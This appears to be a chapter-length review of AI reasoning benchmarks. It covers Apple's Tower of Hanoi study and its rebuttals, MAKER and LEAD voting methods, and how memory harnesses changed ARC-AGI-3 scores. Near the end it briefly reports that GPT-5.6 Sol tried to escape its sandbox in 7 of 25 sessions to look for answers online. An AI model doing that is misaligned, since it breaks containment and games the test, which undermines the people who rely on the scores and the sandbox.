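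The weakest step in the argument is from the lack of a guarantee to impossibility. A model may do well on new data even though no theorem promises that it will. Non-ergodicity alone does not prevent modelling either, since two lines of arithmetic fully describe the gamble. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this simple case does not carry over to real complex systems, but then their argument must depend on the complexity. They also say that people respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If people can do this without a complete mathematical model of the world, it is unclear why a machine would need one, or a complete model of a person. A chess program beats grandmasters without modelling their brains. The argument must also assume that general intelligence, unlike chess, can only come from reproducing the whole human system, and many of their opponents would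 reject that assumption.

The other half of their paper attacks the evidence from benchmarks, and here the facts are mixed. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. The auditors examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from training. Leaked solutions inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct repairs, which lowers scores. The audit is therefore evidence that the benchmark measured ability poorly, but it doesn't show whether overall scores were too high or too low.

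Landgrebe and Smith also compare scores above 70% on that benchmark with about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a version built partly from private code. They acknowledge that its tasks are longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only part of the difference. The 23% dates from SWE-bench Pro's release in 2025, so it doesn't measure what the models of October 2026 can do.

Landgrebe and Smith say the audits weaken the case that machines have general intelligence but do not supply a case that they never will. They predict that tests with constantly renewed, unpublished material will show that models cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training. They think that work on reasoning models, including Apple's 2025 puzzle study, already makes this obvious. Taken literally, the prediction is false, because PENCIL's small model solved puzzles it had never seen. But those puzzles came from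 the same generator as its training examples, and Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean material that differs in kind. They also grant that models achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests designed to prevent leaks. To make the prediction testable, someone would have to specify in advance how different the new material must be.

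## Tower of Hanoi and the claim that reasoning models collapse

The puzzle study that Landgrebe and Smith cite is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on puzzles past a certain size.

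The Tower of Hanoi is the best known of the puzzles. It has three pegs, with disks stacked on the first in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum. The minimum is 7 moves for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,048,575 for twenty.

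Nobody disputes that the models failed on large puzzles. The dispute is about what the failures say about their ability to reason.

### Four puzzles and one long answer

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because they could raise the difficulty gradually and have a program check every move. Published mathematics tests don't allow this, and their answers may have leaked into training data.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where the models mostly failed |
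|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line, by slides and jumps | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is there too | Roughly proportional to *n* | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
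| Blocks World | Restack *n* blocks in a given order | Roughly proportional to *n* | About 30 blocks |

The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and the experimenters added OpenAI's o3-mini where they needed only the final answer. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times. Claude and the DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. They had no tools and had to finish with a complete list of moves. The checker accepted solutions that were longer than necessary but failed any attempt with even one illegal move.

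The experimenters also ran versions of the same models without the long chain of thought. These did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, with fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better at medium difficulty, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on the hardest puzzles. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to generate fewer thinking tokens, although they had most of their token allowance left.

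Shojaee and colleagues also tested the models with a solution method in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should be easier than inventing one, but the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The Tower of Hanoi result is decent evidence that the models have trouble following a known method, but the Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence because of the method supplied. For the Tower of Hanoi, it was the textbook recursive procedure, and anyone who follows that by hand has to remember which of several nested sub-tasks they are in. For Checker Jumping, it was a trial-and-error search that makes a move, carries on and backs up when it gets stuck. Following it faithfully could mean working through many dead ends before finding the 24 moves.

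Shojaee and colleagues conclude that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". A fundamental barrier would have to hold for other models and harnesses, but the study tested a handful of models in one harness, which allowed a single long answer and no tools. Even under those conditions, 25 failures in 25 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to 11%. The researchers also list the narrowness of the puzzles as a limitation.

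Press coverage was less careful. Gary Marcus's column in the Guardian was headlined "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk version nearly every time. It failed on the eight-disk version, which requires 255 correct moves in a row, and the study did not test how many children or adults can do that.

### Lawsen's objections

On 10 June, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the failures came from the design of the experiment. Lawsen acknowledges that Claude Opus did most of the writing, and readers found mistakes in the first version. The corrected version makes three main objections, which are not equally sound.

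The first objection concerns the token limit. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so a complete solution takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1). Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000. With a limit of 64,000, no model could write out the thirteen-disk solution, however well it reasoned. Lawsen's formula gives a maximum puzzle size of 12 to 13 disks. The objection is correct for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks from the revised paper. But the eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit.

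Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before they ran out of room, and suggests instead that they cut their answers short. Someone who repeated the experiment had posted an output in which a model gave the pattern and stopped "to avoid making this too long". Cutting an answer short would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with ten disks the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves. With eight disks, they put it at about move 40 of 255 in one passage and about move 50 in another.

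They also checked whether the random element in how a model picks its tokens was to blame. With randomness turned off, DeepSeek-R1 failed completely at eight disks. With it on, the model had solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and failed completely at nine. (No number of successes out of 25 gives 18.2%, so this figure must come from a different number of attempts.)

For the second objection, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no counts and says in a footnote that the budget was too small to run enough trials for a firm result. More trials would not settle the dispute, because the computer running the program, not the model, works out the 32,767 moves. The program is also a standard exercise that the models had probably seen in training. Shojaee and colleagues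 make that point in defending their ban on tools, which they compare to a mathematics exam where students must integrate by hand even though software could do it.

So the program test supports the claim that the models could state the method. But a model that can state the method may still fail to carry it out to the end, as the models did in the condition where Apple's prompt supplied it.

The third objection is plainly correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the original study counted models as failing when they did not find one. Shojaee and colleagues leave these cases out of the revised paper, explaining only that the puzzle's "dynamics" change at that size. They add that the models had mostly failed by three pairs, a case that can be solved in 11 moves.

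Lawsen also noticed a smaller flaw in the Blocks World test. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be far harder to find than just any valid one, but the checker accepted any valid solution. The prompt printed in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest solution.

### Shorter requests

If long answers were the problem, breaking the puzzle into short requests should solve it. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council tested this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the last one had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from around eight disks.

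In a second arrangement, two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory of the moves so far. This worked worse, and the copies had trouble with as few as four disks. In most trials, they made legal moves but kept looping without making progress.

River Crossing gave the opposite result. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, and the model reliably solved the largest, which had 100 pairs and a four-person boat. (They write "over 100" pairs in their abstract, but their tests stop at 100.) The solution takes 197 trips but is simple. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and this repeats until everyone is across, with every actor always beside their own agent. The model did worst with five pairs in a three-person boat, where few valid routes exist and each needs precise planning. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

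Gemini also had little trouble with the two-person boat, where the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. Their failure looks like a weakness of those models rather than of reasoning models in general.

Another possible cause is that the models lost track of where the disks were. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and returned the new position, so the models didn't have to track the disks themselves. Accuracy fell to zero on smaller puzzles than when the same models wrote out the whole solution at once, because they got stuck in loops. The evidence is thin, with only one run per setting, but it suggests that seeing the current position is not enough if the model also has to choose the next move without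 a method and with a growing record of its own moves in its context.

### How small errors compound

As in the long computations of the previous section, uncorrected errors compound: a model with accuracy *p* per step completes *t* steps with probability *pᵗ*. At 99% per step, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model completes with a chosen success rate *s*:

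*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693 steps. That improvement would raise its score on a test of single questions by less than one percentage point, even though the model can now finish tasks ten times as long.

The effect is drastic in the Tower of Hanoi because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which lowers the chance of success to roughly its square.

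| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically zero | 2% |

A graph of accuracy against the number of disks will drop steeply even if the model is equally accurate on every move. An accuracy of 99.3% per move would produce DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% at eight disks. The same accuracy per move predicts about 3% at nine disks, where the model dropped to about zero.

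However, a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results. With a constant rate, the first mistake would come at about the same move in any large puzzle, but Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve.

Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy per step changes during a task. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. When the models had to answer without a chain of thought, even the best in the first group (Qwen3-32B) had less than a 50% chance of getting all 15 turns right.

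Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, later answers got worse, even in larger models. They call this self-conditioning. Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models did not show it. Self-conditioning also can't explain the first wrong move in a list, and one wrong move was enough to fail Apple's test.

Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could do in a single answer with at least 80% success. Large models that answered directly managed at most six. With a chain of thought, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. They point out that a model could in theory do many of these additions in parallel, whereas each Hanoi move depends on the last, so 2,176 additions are not equivalent to 2,176 Hanoi moves.

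From these results they argue that the models Apple tested failed at execution (carrying out a plan), and that this should not count as an inability to reason. Shojaee and colleagues, however, count reliably executing logical steps as part of reasoning. This disagreement is about what "reasoning" means, so experiments can't settle it, but they can test whether the execution errors can be removed.

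### MAKER's million moves

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin reported a complete, error-free solution for 20 disks. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not produce a long chain of thought. Their system, MAKER, calls the model separately for every move. Each call includes only the information needed for that move, and the model returns the move and the resulting position.

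For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them leads every other by *k* votes. Suppose that the model is right 99% of the time and that all its wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. A single vote then favours the right answer by 99 to 1. A lead of *k* votes favours it by 99ᵏ to 1. For *s* moves, the chance that every decision is right is

*P* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)ˢ

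With *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 1,048,575, the formula gives the following results.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong decision on one move | Chance that all 1,048,575 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (accept the first answer) | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Increasing the required lead by one vote can thus turn probable failure into near-certain success. In the actual run, a lead of three was enough because gpt-4.1-mini made only about one error in 1,000 answers. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success.

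The voting has to happen after every move. Sinha and colleagues had tried majority voting on whole answers in their addition task and gained little. Long answers can go wrong in many places, so two seldom match. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that their method's cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. With one move per call, the number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

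The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got no move wrong both times. They also had MAKER discard answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since confused answers tended to ramble. Even so, one move took 18 votes. In the wrong answers they print for that move, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook disk 14 for the top disk, when disk 2 was on top of it.

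People had already divided the task into single moves for MAKER, and every prompt contained a complete method. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. Each call also received the current position and the previous move, which the method needs to determine which half of the rule applies. The software carried this information from call to call and discarded everything else.

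Meyerson and colleagues are open about this and say they wanted to test execution separately from insight. The one full run they report shows that the system can solve 20 disks. It doesn't show that gpt-4.1-mini could find the method, or that it could solve 20 disks without the software. On its own, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, so the case for reliability depends on the formula and the measured error rates.

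### Steps on which the model is usually wrong

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right one 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten lowers that to less than 2%.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) asked newer models for one move per call and put the best strategy in the prompt. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. In Checker Jumping, most moves were nearly error-free, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, so the difficulty doesn't seem to lie in the puzzle itself.

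Their remedy, also called LEAD, lets the model look ahead. The system first collects several one-move answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, it collects eight-move sequences, some starting from the current position and some from the one before, and takes a vote on which current move they imply. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. Pushkin and Abbé ran 50 trials of each setting below.

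| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 failed every time at 15 checkers, nearly always succeeded at 16 and failed every time at 17. A few bad positions that occur at some sizes but not others can explain that pattern, but the length of the solution can't. The 15-checker puzzle takes 255 moves, as many as the eight-disk tower.

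GPT-5.2 also depended less on having the work divided into smaller pieces. On the larger puzzles, it did better when it could make any number of moves before a restart than when it had to stop after each one. Pushkin and Abbé ran both OpenAI models at low reasoning effort, so these scores may understate what the models can do.

In MAKER and LEAD, software passes the exact position from one call to the next. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a model carry the information between calls itself. They asked gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character fingerprint. The tools did the arithmetic over 196 calls, but the model had to copy four large numbers correctly from each call to the next, and any mistake would make the fingerprint wrong.

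The model produced a fingerprint in 34 runs through one hosting company, and 21 of those (62%) were correct. Another 71 runs produced none. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 20%, but that is too low because some were development runs that the experimenters aborted. For comparison, a model with 99% accuracy per call would get 14% of runs right. Through a second company, the same model produced two fingerprints in 73 runs, and both were wrong. Pai and Xian describe their counts as provisional.

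The runs succeeded only when the model's earlier reasoning stayed in its context, and they collapsed when the software removed it. The same condition comes up again with the ARC-AGI-3 scores. MAKER, by contrast, works by discarding the history, which it can do because its software already holds everything needed for the next move. Whether a long record helps or harms a model therefore depends on what else in the system stores the state of the task.

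### Which claims survive

Apple's central measurement holds up. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini could not reliably write out a correct eight-disk solution in a single answer without tools, and neither the token limit nor a habit of abbreviating explains this. Apple also found that giving the models the method made little difference. This holds for the recursive Hanoi procedure, but not for every way of writing the method down.

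The claim of a fundamental barrier does not follow from these failures. A small, steady error rate would produce much the same collapse, and training has been reducing that kind of weakness. The proofs about memory do not support the claim either, because the eight-disk solution fits easily into the context window. Any system that makes errors and cannot correct them will plausibly always fail at some length when it must give a single unaided answer, but this applies equally to a person with a pencil, so we learn little about reasoning from it.

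MAKER is good evidence that an unreliable model can be part of a very reliable system when the steps are small, the method is known and the errors are scattered. Meyerson and colleagues hope to extend this to work on the scale of whole organisations, but they acknowledge that some important problems may not divide up in this way. The core of their approach, one-move calls with voting, completed a million moves on one puzzle but, with o4-mini, succeeded in only 16% of attempts at 168 moves on another.

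## ARC-AGI-3 scores under two ways of keeping memory

MAKER could discard the history of its run because every request repeated the rules. A player in an ARC-AGI-3 game sees the current position but has to discover the rules, so a model that forgets what it has discovered must start again.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%. In September it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses that kept different information between moves. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. Much of the press coverage gave only the higher score, alongside 7.8% for an older model that ARC Prize had tested with the lower-scoring harness.

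### The games and the score

Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what these actions do or what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so winning the first level by luck helps little afterwards.

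ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. ARC Prize published 25 of them as a demonstration and keeps 55 for a competition. It tests commercial models on the remaining 55, the semi-private set. It does not publish these games, but it has to send them to the developers' servers during a test.

The score depends on how few actions a model needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, gives this formula for each level that a model completes:

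level score = (actions by the median successful human ÷ actions by the model)²

If the human needed 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25%. Reasoning does not count as an action, and beating the human earns only a small, capped bonus. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the human did, by which point finishing would earn only about 4%.

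A model would score 7.8% if it finished every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as the human, or if it matched the human in one game out of 13 and finished nothing in the others. The score is therefore not the share of games won, which the blogger Alberto overlooked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* when he took 7.8% to mean that the model solves fewer than 1 in 10 games.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games also needs an explanation of how ARC Prize chose them. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two finished. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48%.

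ARC Prize has also revised the scoring rule. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. The paper's April revision uses the median successful player as the baseline and lists the same model at 0.50%.

### What the model could remember between moves

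To test a language model, the harness sends it the grid as text, and the model replies with an action. A reasoning model produces a chain of thought before it replies, which many developers hide from users. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness deleted this hidden reasoning after every move. OpenAI's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them.

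The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 grids even at one character per cell. Games can last for hundreds of moves. A model that learned on its tenth move what a key does could lose that finding by its sixtieth unless it had copied it into its notes.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products, keeping the model's private reasoning and using compaction instead of cutting off the oldest messages. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time on each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. The model and the games were the same in both runs, so this is good evidence that the standard score understated what Sol could do with its memory intact. However,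 OpenAI ran the test itself, and the two scores do not show how much of the gain came from retained reasoning and how much from compaction.

The result fits Pai and Xian's finding that gpt-oss-120b could complete a long computation only while its earlier reasoning stayed in the context. It also casts doubt on part of the diagnosis in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize had published in May. That analysis used 160 replays to explain why the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize found that the models noticed what an action did without turning it into a general rule, mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and finished levels without learning how they worked.

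GPT-5.5 would name the right idea and then go back to guessing what sort of game it was playing. Repeatedly losing its own reasoning could well cause this, so some of what ARC Prize described as a weakness of the model may have come from the harness. OpenAI's experiment used a later model, so it can't show whether this happened with GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 had the opposite problem. It settled on a wrong theory and acted on it with confidence, which forgetting explains poorly.

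### Why 38.3% does not compare with 7.8% or 30.2%

Two articles soon compared OpenAI's 38.3% with scores from a different set of games. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) compared it with Sol's official 7.8% and attributed a fivefold gain to the harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared it with the 30.2% scored by Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released five days before OpenAI's post.

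| Score | Model | Games | Harness | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | ARC Prize's standard | ARC Prize |
| 13.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | ARC Prize's standard | OpenAI |
| 38.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Reasoning kept, older context summarised | OpenAI |
| 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | ARC Prize's standard | ARC Prize |

The 7.8% and 38.3% scores came from different games and harnesses. With the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones, so the choice of games alone makes a large difference. Changing the memory settings raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, a factor of about 2.9.

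In the comparison with Opus 5, the model differs as well. A semi-private score for Sol with OpenAI's settings, or a public score for Opus 5 with equivalent settings, would show which model scored higher when both kept their reasoning.

No simple correction converts a public score into a semi-private one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as intentionally easier than the semi-private ones, but the November 2026 version of its *Official Testing Policy* describes them as harder, with models expected to do better on the semi-private set. Sol's results fit the paper's description, but a different model could show the opposite pattern.

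Even the comparison between 7.8% and 30.2% may not be entirely fair. According to The Decoder, one point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the same harness put OpenAI's model at a greater disadvantage than Anthropic's.

### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games under two conditions. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's memory features, which for Astra keep its private reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it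 answers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

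With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Effort made a large difference when the model kept only its notes, but hardly any when it also kept the rest of its memory.

If "none" in the bottom row really switches private reasoning off, the adapter has little of it to preserve. The rise from 35.2% to 96.7% would then have to come from something else in the adapter, most obviously its treatment of older context. This is only an inference, because ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

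With the Standard harness, Astra did surprisingly better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At low effort, the model may have done some of its thinking in private and lost it. Chance could also play a part, because ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once rather than average several runs.

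For the same reason, the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little. The two scores usually given, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results with each harness, but they come from different levels of effort. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%.

Besides scoring higher, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast on the public and semi-private games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort.

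Astra made up for some of the missing memory by taking good notes. In the replays, it invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record positions, rules and unfinished plans. One short line gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing. The Standard harness therefore partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself, which is useful for long tasks but is a different skill from working out the rules of a game.

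### How 99.9% came to stand beside 7.8%

ARC Prize published both Astra scores in the same table on launch day, but the comparison that spread was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW traces this comparison through the coverage and acknowledges having printed it too, without mentioning the harnesses. OpenAI's launch post gave Astra's score as 99.99%, though several figures in the post changed after publication.

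Some writers stated the condition when they reported the higher score. Buntz (2026) included it in the 3 September headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The programmer Simon Willison gave the 99.9% score alongside the lower score and named the harness.

On the semi-private games, at maximum reasoning effort and with the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. Astra's score is eight times as high, which is a very large improvement for a model released two months later. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness makes the improvement look like a factor of 13. Of the 92 points between those two scores, 55 appear when the model changes and the harness stays the same, and the other 37 appear when Astra gets the Provider Adapter. The split might differ if the harness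 were changed first, but checking that would require a semi-private score for Sol with the adapter.

The comparison also assumes that the Standard harness was the same in July and September. Around the beginning of June, ARC Prize announced a new default prompt for it in a thread titled *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The new prompt explicitly invited models to carry context forward along with their chosen action. Sol was tested in July, after this change, so the change does not affect the comparison with Astra. But GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% dates from before the change, so part of the apparent eighteenfold improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol could have come from the prompt.

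There is less evidence about whether the setup changed between July and September. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* did not label harnesses in July, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defined both in September. The new label could be a name for the existing setup, which would fit OpenAI's July description of visible notes without retained reasoning. These descriptions do not show that all the code stayed the same, but ARC Prize publishes the code, so readers can check its version history.

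The budgets may also have differed. In the June thread, ARC Prize reported that a test of Claude Opus 4.8 had gone over its $10,000 limit, and announced a hard limit on the cost of each game. The policy still caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the table cost more than that. If the limit applied to Sol in July, Astra had a larger budget under the otherwise matched condition.

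### A common interface or the provider's own settings

ARC Prize uses a common interface so that its comparison of models doesn't depend on how much engineering each company has put into its memory software. It also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these minimal conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and that people who use ChatGPT or its coding assistant Codex get a system that keeps that reasoning. It argues that a test that deletes the reasoning therefore measures a product that hardly anyone uses.

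Both sides are right, but they are answering different questions. Someone choosing between models for a program that will store only short notes should look at the Standard scores. A company that plans to use OpenAI's recommended settings will learn more from the Provider Adapter scores.

The common interface may affect models differently. When the harness deletes private reasoning, a model that does most of its reasoning there loses more than one that reasons in its visible replies. A fair comparison of abilities would have to account for this, just as Lampinen's short prompt accounted for the training that people had received on nested sentences.

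ARC Prize says it tries to test people and AI systems the same way. The people who set the human baseline had no notepad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. In that respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test than the Standard harness is.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's experiment in July. The Decoder reports that he rules out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every developer using a company's models can switch on, as long as they weren't designed for this benchmark. He conceded that this could be unfair to some companies because their settings differ, but found that acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. Retained reasoning and compaction qualify as general settings, and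 ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

Custom harnesses are banned because the ingenuity behind a score may belong to the people who built the harness. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a program that uses no intelligence and scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

To test a more realistic case, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. Duke University's harness let a model write Python code to search its record of past moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On the game BP35, it scored 0% either way.

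ARC Prize concludes that custom harnesses do not carry over from games their builders have seen to unfamiliar ones. The 0% on BP35 shows that this harness was not a general solution. But TR87 is not among the three games that the paper lists as the researchers' targets, and the researchers had no access to the full public set at the time. If the list is complete, the harness did carry over to at least one new game. The two results then show that its benefit was very uneven, which is a weaker conclusion than ARC Prize's. The 97.1% on TR87 also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and send valid actions, so an inability to do either does not explain its score of zero without the harness.

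Chollet's distinction will be harder to apply as general products improve. A coding assistant that saves files and writes its own search programs resembles the Duke harness, but nobody built it for these games. ARC Prize predicts in its paper that the best general ideas from custom harnesses will move into the companies' own systems, as happened with chain of thought.

### Near-perfect scores for Claude Opus 5

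Several developers have reported near-perfect results with Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's test. One of them, Jeremy Berman, gave it access to Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, a command for making moves and a log of everything that had happened so far. According to *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the model scored 96.2% on the 25 public games at a total cost of $540. It wrote 269 programs to read the grid, search for moves or simulate a game.

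Berman also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the same setup, with Codex in place of Claude Code. It scored 73.7%, lower than Opus 5. This is a fairer comparison than 38.3% against 30.2%, because both models played the same games with similar tools. In 7 of the 25 sessions, Sol tried to get out of its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, to look for answers online.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even higher score, 99.95%, for Opus 5 with the company's toolkit for building AI agents. The score covers 25 games, the number in the public set. The model could search a log file and run its own scripts. Strands Agents attributes the gap between its score and the official 30.16% to the harness. It also cites a score of 100% for Opus 5 with a harness from the chip company Nvidia.

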